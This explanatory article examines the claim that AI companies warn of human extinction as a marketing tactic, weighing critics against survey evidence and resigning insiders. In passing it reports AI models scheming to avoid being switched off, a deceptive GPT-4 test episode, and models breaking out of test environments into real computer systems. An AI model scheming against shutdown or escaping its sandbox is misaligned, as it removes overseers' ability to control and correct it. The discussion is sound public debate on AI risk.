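# "AI doom is marketing": the claim that AI companies warn of extinction to sell their products

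## What the claim says and where it comes from

"AI doom is marketing" is shorthand for the accusation that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence systems are advertising their technology when they warn that it could wipe out humanity. The accusers reason that a technology able to end the world must be very powerful, and that people will pay for powerful products. Newspaper columnists, scholars of technology and campaigners against AI have all made the charge since 2023. In 2026 the head of one AI company made it against another company.

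The claim appeals to people because the AI industry talks about its products in an unusual way. Car makers and drug companies do not volunteer that their next product might kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. Senior people in AI say roughly this in public and give numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

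Those figures do not all measure the same thing. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all or nearly all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, which people might well survive. Amodei's 25% is vaguer than either, and quoting it as an extinction estimate overstates it.

Insiders who warn about AI usually say they build it anyway because somebody will, so careful people had better get there first. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reports that answer with some scorn, since it uses the danger of AI as the reason for creating it. The accusers have a more commercial explanation, and Brian Merchant gave an early and full version of it in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He asked why an executive would keep returning to the stage to say how worried he is about the product he is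 selling, and answered that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy".

### The statement of May 2023

The industry's best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign.

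The 22-word statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it doesn't ask any company to stop doing anything. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, but the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reports that executives of the major AI companies did not. A suspicious reader will notice that the executives signed the text that committed them to nothing.

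But the signatories also include the climate writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and a former UN disarmament chief, none of whom was selling an AI product. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier, saying that he wanted to be free to talk about the dangers. If the marketing charge applies to the statement, it applies to only some of the signatories, and people who make the charge have to explain why the others signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained the executives' behaviour differently. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* (2023) quotes him describing the statement as a "coming out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private.

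### Criti-hype

Many of the accusers use the word "criti-hype", which predates ChatGPT. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reprints the core of Vinsel's argument. Entrepreneurs and their publicists claim that some new technology will transform society, and they dwell on the benefits. Some critics then accept that the change will be extraordinary but replace the benefits with horrors. It is as if they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes", Vinsel writes. He is especially critical of academics, who since at least the 1990s have won grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another and, in his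 view, have often inflated the promoters' claims in the process.

Vinsel's examples come from the debate over social media. One is Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* describes technology companies that harvest personal data to predict and steer what people do. Another is *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former technology workers describe how their old employers manipulate users. He complains that such critics repeat the companies' claims about their own powers of persuasion without evidence that those powers exist.

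The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow explains why this helps the companies in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* (2022), using the example of online advertising. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium by claiming that their algorithms change minds. Doctorow argues that when Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people, he endorsed their sales pitch. The measured effects are much smaller than the companies claim. When Facebook experimented on 61 million users to see whether it could get them to vote, it produced about 280,000 extra votes, well under 1% of the people involved.

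In Vinsel's account of criti-hype, companies promote their technology and outside critics warn about it. The term is now most often used for companies that issue the warnings themselves, which Vinsel's account doesn't cover. Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition and says that an industry declaring its own product a threat to humanity is "exactly" what the term means, though the definition doesn't quite fit that case. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, goes further and redefines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology. Scholars still use the older sense. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, uses the term for outside criticism that relies on hype.

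In *Criti-Hype*, which he posted on Pluralistic on 2 February 2021, Doctorow compares some repentant technologists to a man who brags about his humility. He argues that they confess to being evil geniuses in order to be seen as geniuses. His example is AI scientists who announce that they are about to cause mass unemployment, which exaggerates what their AI can do while seeming to admit a sin.

When the claim is about companies instead of critics, the warning has to persuade in a different way. Obama's words are useful to an advertising company because he doesn't work there. A chief executive has no such independence, so his warning has to persuade by sounding like an admission against his own interest. Vinsel's essay was about critics, so it gives no evidence that this works. His complaint is also easier to check than the later one. You can check whether a critic has believed a press release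 by comparing the critic's claims with what the technology can do, but to check whether a company warns of extinction in order to sell, you need to know something about its purposes or its customers.

### What exactly is the accusation?

People who say "it's marketing" may mean any of several things, and the differences decide what would count as evidence.

The deliberate version of the claim is that companies issue extinction warnings in order to sell their products, whether or not they believe the warnings. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, states it in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), and the rest of the headline gives the motive as money. Showing that an executive is sincerely afraid would not be enough to refute this version, because he can still choose his moment and audience to help sales. Evidence of purpose would support it, such as internal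 plans, or warnings that are stronger in front of buyers and weaker where they might cost the company money.

The effect version makes the more modest claim that the warnings help sales and investment, whatever the speakers believe or intend. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues for it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He says that the "doomsday handwringing" of Amodei and of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in alarm, is part of the sell, "intentional or not". Evidence of intent, such as a leaked memo, could not settle this claim. Sales figures might, but only alongside a hard-to-get estimate of sales without the warnings, because a company that grows while its chief executive talks about extinction might have grown faster if he had kept quiet.

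Critics don't always keep to one version of the claim. Seymour's headline refers to an aggressive sales pitch, but in the article he says he doesn't doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers he writes about. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, called the May 2023 statement "a form of bluffing", then told Popular Science of its signatories: "They mean well. Most of them." He presumably had different signatories in mind for each remark, since it is difficult to bluff while meaning well.

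The claim sometimes goes further, from "they profit by saying it" to "it isn't true". The standfirst of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) describes AI's power to destroy humanity as a story that the industry has imposed. Jones says there is no evidence for the danger and compares the warnings to technology bosses' failed forecasts, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years. Such a record is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's word, but whether the danger is real depends on the other evidence. People can profit from fear of a real danger, as burglar-alarm salesmen do. Serazio says explicitly that the risks can be real.

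The serious critics who do deny the danger make a separate argument for that. Seymour writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so anyone who says it schemes to avoid being switched off is mistaking a way of describing the system for a cause inside it. The obvious reply is that a system that reliably behaves as if it had goals can do damage whether or not it really has them. Neither the argument nor the reply depends on whether AI companies have products to sell.

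### The alleged motives

The accusers also disagree about what the companies get out of fear.

Most people who make this claim mean that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are. Serazio has the best one-line statement of it: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Merchant distinguishes two kinds of buyer. Individuals try the frightening new service out of curiosity, while corporate managers, who bring in more money, sign contracts because they fear falling behind competitors. Marx adds investors as a third audience.

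Much of the evidence for this motive concerns warnings about things other than extinction. In March 2023, Merchant cited Altman's remark that he was "a little bit scared", a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist about misuse, and a company paper on jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses an unsettling episode in the safety document that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model. OpenAI's account left out the human prompts and interventions, and the article suggests that such tales are "the best advertising money can't buy". That may be right, but a story about a cunning chatbot flatters the product in a way that a story about everyone dying may not, so proof that the first kind sells doesn't establish that the second does.

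The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the companies are saying "look over here" and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), from the university's Tech Policy Lab, repeats her remarks. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute had said much the same on the day of the 2023 statement, calling it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Neither Bender nor Baker offers a measurement of the trade-off they describe.

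This motive is the closest to Vinsel's own concerns. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he criticises progressive academics for studying whatever technology is currently hyped when older ones are already hurting people. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* applies the same concern to law, contrasting "wishful worries" with "actual agonies". Its example is emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act addressed mass emotional manipulation, which the paper counts as a wishful worry. Campaigners then steered the drafting towards the harm such software does in practice.

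Regulatory capture means shaping rules to protect established companies from competitors. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, writes that executives want to "scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write". The suspicion dates back to the 2023 statement, which appeared two weeks after Altman testified to the US Senate. The Los Angeles Times report noted that Facebook had once asked for regulation and then joined the discussions when the laws were written. But critics disagree about what the companies want from government. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the talk of danger helps to keep regulators away. Whether the companies lobby for or against legislation should therefore show which account is right.

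These motives can conflict. A warning that impresses investors can also reach lawmakers. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning the product those investors hope for, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### When the charge flared up

- **Spring 2023.** The open letter calling for a six-month pause appears in late March, and Merchant's column follows on 31 March. The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on 30 May.
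- **April 2026.** On 7 April Anthropic announces that it will not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Altman, himself a signatory of the 2023 statement, accuses Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* records.
- **September 2026.** Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agrees with his warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports both on 9 September. Marx and Seymour publish their essays a week later.
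- **October 2026.** Jones and Serazio renew the charge on 8 and 9 October, while Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public.

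## The case that extinction warnings work as advertising

For a warning about extinction to sell software, four things have to happen:

1. Someone at an AI company warns that the technology could kill everyone, and listeners conclude that it must be very powerful.
2. Customers and investors conclude that anything so powerful must also be useful, and worth a lot of money.
3. Journalists and frightened members of the public pass the warning on, so the company gets the publicity for nothing.
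4. The company that gave the warning comes to look like the responsible one, which customers would rather buy from and lawmakers would rather trust.

Extinction warnings can work as advertising even if they are sincere. A terrified executive makes AI seem as powerful as a lying one does, and is probably more convincing.

Serazio's joke about work emails infers that AI is useful from the claim that it is powerful. That inference needs more defence than critics usually give it. Nerve gas, for example, is powerful but has no use in an office. The usual extinction scenario also involves an AI that pursues goals its owners never gave it, which a corporate buyer would ordinarily consider a defect.

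Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, partly explain how such warnings could sell AI in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an interview about their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Bender complains of "citations to the future", in which people who sell AI ask buyers to judge today's product by what later versions will do. Nobody buys a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will do 50. An extinction warning is usually about a later version too. It can make today's chatbot look like an early form of something very powerful, while placing the risk of disobedience in the future. Hanna adds that the fear of missing out, which Merchant saw in corporate managers, also affects teachers, who worry that they are failing to prepare their students. People who believe AI is inevitable have a reason to buy it now, even if they hate the prospect.

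The free publicity is easier to document. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, counted 159 million views for the post in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the company. Newton takes such warnings seriously but grants that AI firms "can reasonably be accused of marketing". Some of the publicity starts in the companies' own documents. For instance, the writer Yuval Noah Harari retold OpenAI's unsettling story about GPT-4 in almost the same form. Quanta Magazine points out that the safety documents containing such stories resemble the list of side effects in a drug commercial, although companies publish the documents voluntarily.

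Attention does not necessarily lead to sales, though. When Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", many people took it for calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. According to Axios, many others took it for a nightmare communications gaffe. A statement that observers can read either way is poor evidence that such statements sell. AI stocks also fell during that week's warnings, as even Lennard (2026), who is hostile to the companies, mentions in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

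### Critics who think the power is imaginary

Bender and Hanna believe that the companies are exaggerating from the start. Their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, came a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. It compares language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, because people frame a prompt as a question and then interpret the output as an answer. They say the models produce fluent text but have no understanding of it, "let alone the ability to reason".

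On this view, an extinction warning is a boast about how powerful AI is. Bender told KQED that doomers and boosters agree that AI is "a thing" and that it is imminent and inevitable. They differ only over whether it will kill us all or solve all our problems, so she considers them two sides of the same coin. She was still criticizing the warnings in May 2026, when the Tech Policy Lab quoted her describing the companies' latest alarms as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

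Bender and Hanna also object that talk of extinction distracts regulators from existing harms. In the 2023 article they list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft by management software, and complain that corporate research reports point regulators towards imaginary scenarios instead. In the KQED interview Hanna recalls a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. She thinks it was the wrong question to ask while armies were using automated systems to choose targets.

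Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, takes a position close to this one but says more about why audiences respond. When the 2023 statement came out, she mocked it as tech leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute, which she advises. Around the same time she said that "Ghost stories are contagious", a remark that OODA Loop reprinted, and that it is exciting to be afraid. That would explain why people pass the warnings on without being paid. It also means that no company has to plan a campaign, because frightening stories spread whether or not the first person to tell them was selling anything.

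The Living Library quotes a more sweeping remark by Whittaker from 2023, that there was no more evidence then than in 1950 that AI would pose existential risks. The same coverage quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, who called the doomerism "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and called it "an absurd use of our time". Both worked for companies with AI to promote, so if warning of extinction were plainly good for business, it's odd that they dismissed it. They may have judged that reassurance suited their own customers better, but in that case the advertising value of fear depends a good deal on who is selling and to whom.

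Whittaker's main complaint is moral and would stand even if the warnings sold nothing. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that low-wage workers, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe are already at risk from AI systems, and that treating a risk as serious only once it threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that the others don't matter. El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* reported in October 2026 that she still questions the apocalyptic predictions and warns about negligent use of AI.

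### Critics who grant that the fear is real

Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues in Jacobin that when insiders call their product a threat to the species, they are also claiming that their work is of the highest importance and deserves unprecedented investment. For support, he draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* and recalls that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, used to say that climate change was bad but wouldn't kill everyone, whereas AI could. Such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

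This is a better example for the critics than most of the ones they use, because the warning was about extinction and it helped start a company years before there was a chatbot to sell. But Musk was funding work on a danger that he said he wanted someone to handle. A bank that buys Claude to summarise documents isn't doing that. The episode therefore shows that fear of extinction can raise money from people who share the fear, but it doesn't explain why ordinary customers buy AI products.

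Michael Serazio argues that AI companies need a story big enough to justify their spending, because AI is very expensive and its business model is still speculative. He writes that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and asks, "What else would all that capital be paying for?" This argument works better for investors than the joke about work emails does for customers. Investors are buying a share of the distant future, and a warning that a technology might end the world implies that the technology will be important.

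Serazio quotes Coxon's denial, "This is not a marketing stunt", and answers that alarm and advertising are not mutually exclusive. He is right about that, but it makes his position very hard to refute. He also says the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious. Somebody could check this claim, but AI's abilities grew over the same years, so people who were sincerely worried would have become more frenzied too.

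Lennard, who focuses more on distraction than on sales, also declines to guess what executives believe. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres was spreading across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She writes that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms that people already know about.

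### The opposite of the tobacco strategy

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, asks why AI companies don't behave like other industries in trouble. According to Kayser-Bril, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence that smoking kills by repeatedly asking for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. Other industries copied them, and Kayser-Bril says that experts for Meta and YouTube did so as recently as March 2026, when the two companies were defending themselves in court against the charge that they design addictive products.

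AI executives have reversed this tactic by talking up future harm instead of casting doubt on present harm. Even the nuclear industry, which has had real catastrophes to explain, always played down the danger of its reactors. Kayser-Bril thinks the AI companies' approach made present harms look small by comparison and let the companies argue that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them. He thinks this took no conspiracy, and that the executives probably saw how well the story worked and "pushed ahead".

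His evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence fits his theory, but ordinary lobbying by companies and governments that disliked the law for economic reasons could also explain it, and he gives no evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

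The tobacco comparison has another difficulty. If frightening the public about your own product is such a good way to sell it, it's surprising that no industry discovered this in the seventy years after the Plaza meeting. Perhaps AI is the only product that danger makes glamorous, since nobody admires a cigarette for being lethal. Or perhaps AI executives talk differently from tobacco executives because many of them were worried before they had anything to sell. Kayser-Bril's contrast describes well how strange their behaviour is, but it is consistent with both explanations.

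Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop work at once, and that companies that don't are frightening millions of people for their shareholders' benefit. His argument leaves out companies that believe their warnings but think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse.

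### Claude Mythos Preview

The critics' main recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. Anthropic cited the model's "large increase in capabilities" and worried that people would use it for cyberattacks. It gave selected organisations access through the Project Glasswing consortium so that they could strengthen their defences first. Altman called this decision "fear-based marketing".

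Anthropic made the boast and the warning in a single sentence, because it was withholding the model for being so good. The press reported the news widely. Anthropic then appeared as the company that could have released a dangerous product and chose not to, and organisations that wanted protection had to approach it.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, compares the episode to IBM's alleged sales tactics in the 1970s. Gene Amdahl, an engineer who had left IBM to build competing computers, accused its salesmen of spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt" among his potential customers. Kherroubi Garcia thinks AI companies now do the same with their own products, to show that they alone can be trusted with them. But IBM's salesmen wanted customers to fear a competitor's machines, and salesmen don't gain by making customers afraid of their own. Fear of Mythos helps Anthropic only if customers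 conclude that a similar model from a less careful company would be worse.

Altman was an odd person to make the accusation. He had signed the 2023 statement, he sells a competing product, and his company had done much the same thing in February 2019, when it held back a language model called GPT-2 over "concerns about malicious applications". Kherroubi Garcia cites that announcement as an early case of the strategy. The precedent is a good reason to want evidence about Mythos that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

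In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Mythos Preview and one researcher had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had strong reasons to defend their own work and no interest in flattering Anthropic, so their withdrawal is better evidence than any press release. In November, the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* described organisations racing to patch flaws that AI systems had found. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, and finding a weakness in a mathematical scheme is different from breaking into a hospital's network. But the results make it very hard to argue that Anthropic invented the model's abilities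 to get attention.

The announcement could still have been advertising. A true warning can sell a product just as well as a false one, and usually for longer, because customers who test the claim find that it is true. Altman's phrase could fairly describe the announcement's effect even if everything Anthropic said was accurate and its motives were decent.

The dispute was about cyberattacks, however, and nobody needed to believe in extinction to take either side. Mythos is good evidence that a warning about a specific, near danger can attract customers, who in this case had something to buy. A bank that hears about a new kind of cyberattack can pay to find the holes in its software before attackers do, but it can't buy protection from human extinction. Extinction warnings would have to work in the vaguer way, through a general impression of power.

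### How much of the case needs the systems to be weak?

In 2023 Bender and Hanna singled out OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems that were not in their training data, and objected that nobody could test this while the company kept the data secret. The objection was reasonable at the time, but as of late 2026 people can test the claim without seeing the data, by giving a model a problem that no human has solved. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many hard puzzles. The proof comes with a version that a computer can check line by line. The model can't have copied the proof's construction from its training data. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the construction is completely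 new.

Bender can still say that the system doesn't understand its own proof. Whether it does is a real philosophical question, but customers and people worried about AI don't need the answer, since both care about what the system can do. The comparison of doomers and boosters to two sides of one coin is also weaker if AI really is powerful, because their agreement about its power no longer suggests a shared delusion. And criti-hype, in Lee Vinsel's sense, requires somebody to repeat an inflated claim, so the word doesn't apply where the claim is accurate.

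A sceptic about extinction can accept all of these results, because being able to prove theorems is far from being able to kill everyone. Whittaker's comparison with 1950 is harder to defend, because there are now capable systems to examine. Her complaint about whose danger counts doesn't depend on the technology being weak, and neither do most of the harms on Bender and Hanna's list. Some of those harms get worse as the systems improve. For example, employers can replace staff more easily with software that works well.

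Other people on the left have noticed that the charge of hype can mislead. A day after *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* came out, Leigh Phillips warned the same readers in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) not to dismiss real dangers as hype or treat whistleblowers as tech bros. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay by critics of AI, argues that calling doomerism advertising "falls woefully short" as an account of what is happening while people are losing work.

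Seymour's point about investment and Serazio's about alarm doubling as advertisement don't depend on AI systems being weak. Neither does Kayser-Bril's account of what executives gain by changing the subject, apart from his remark that their fears owe more to *The Terminator* than to facts. But the idea that doom sells AI is harder to defend if the systems are strong. Hinting that a feeble product might end the world can help a company a lot, because it has little else to show. If its model has just settled a famous conjecture, though, the company can put the proof on its website, and it's not obvious how much an extinction warning adds to that.

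## The case that the warnings are not a sales tactic

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who has blogged about AI for many years, thinks this is one of the few easy questions in the field. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he calls the stories about advertising, distraction and regulatory capture all "clearly false". He says that experts outside the companies are just as worried as experts inside them, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate PR stunt is "demonstrably false" (transcript on openparliament.ca).

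### The worry is older than the companies

Alexander's strongest evidence is a 62-page document dated 27 October 2013. It records Dario Amodei discussing strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines for years, and several other people with the same worry. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Alexander says Amodei didn't work in technology, so he had nothing to advertise.

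By 2017 Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI. He told a podcast that he mainly worked on safety, on what was then a two-person team, and that he hoped competing AI organisations would cooperate. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. In the New Yorker's account, which Alexander quotes, Hedley remembers that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one man's memory of old meetings, and Amodei had hired him. But if talk of catastrophe was a good way to raise money, it's odd that the executive who most wanted to raise money didn't see the point of it.

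Krueger, who says he was in the field well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told the committee that concern about extinction goes back decades.

The best counterargument is that an executive can use a belief he has long held to sell a new product. Nothing Amodei said in 2013 can show why he chose a particular moment to speak in 2026. But the early record makes the marketing theory much less necessary. Brian Merchant originally asked why an executive would keep saying such alarming things about his own product, and a fairly good explanation is that he was already saying them before he had one.

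### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander next cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. He writes that "Neither was affiliated with a major AI company". That is wrong as worded, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions a few lines earlier. He should have said that Hinton gave up the affiliation to campaign. LeCun, who still says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

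Either side can quote eminent people, so surveys are more useful. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has run four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Alexander relies on the latest, from 2024, which had 1,580 respondents, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the probability that AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more. He adds that 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

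Grace has explained her method in most detail for the 2023 round, and she says the other rounds were very similar. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) heard from 2,778 researchers in that round. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer was 5% for most wordings of the question and 10% for one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the main question, so a minority must have given very high figures.

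Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took part in the survey, and those who fear doom may have been more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the team paid respondents about $50 to bring in people who didn't care about the subject, and that hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the questions about extinction. Her most convincing check was to look separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. She also found medians of at least 5% in both industry and academia. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Alexander's claim that outsiders are as worried as insiders, but it is a loose one, because two medians of "at least 5%" could still differ widely.

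A higher response rate wouldn't fix the problems with the question. It combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it measures something close to existential risk, and Grace says there is some evidence that few respondents have literal extinction in mind. The answers can also change greatly with how the question is asked. In another study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after the researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that nobody has replicated this, but it's a good reason not to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the question altogether.

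For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and asked them to answer, in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control, meaning the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of the people they invited, as Grace noted.

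The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Someone who sees a 5% chance of AI ending humanity, and is certain it will fill the internet with fake news, could reasonably name either as the top worry. Answers were also spread over some fifty categories, so 3% is not quite as low as it sounds. But the London survey does make Alexander's "just as concerned" hard to accept. Jacob Coxon resigned over a danger that 97% of its respondents did not name first. Both surveys date from 2024 or earlier. Alexander is guessing when he says the numbers would be higher now, but he may well be right, given how much the systems have improved.

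So moderate worry is common among people who have no AI product to sell, but the intense alarm of September 2026 is not typical of the field. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that campaigners against extinction have produced bestsellers and raised perhaps a billion dollars. His point is fair about campaigners, who do have something to sell, but it has little force against an academic who filled in a questionnaire for $50.

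### People who gave up money to warn

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because it would be too expensive for someone without that belief. Daniel Kokotajlo gave one when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit to warn about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

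Coxon had worked on technical teams at OpenAI for two or three years before he moved to Anthropic in 2026. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. PBS recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

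His post is best known for the line "This is not a marketing stunt", but the next sentence is more useful evidence. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. Someone using fear to sell a product would sound more frightened in the press than in private.

Evan Hubinger backed him early the next morning. In addition to the widely quoted sentence about killing all humans, Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. These statements are poor advertising for a company weeks away from selling shares. TechSpot reports that he also said the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about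 AI systems that improve themselves until they become superintelligent. His worry was therefore not about the models Anthropic sells now.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and that employees receive their first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would come under pressure to do so. Someone trying to cause as much trouble as possible would have claimed more, but a cynic could answer that his account was rather favorable to Anthropic.

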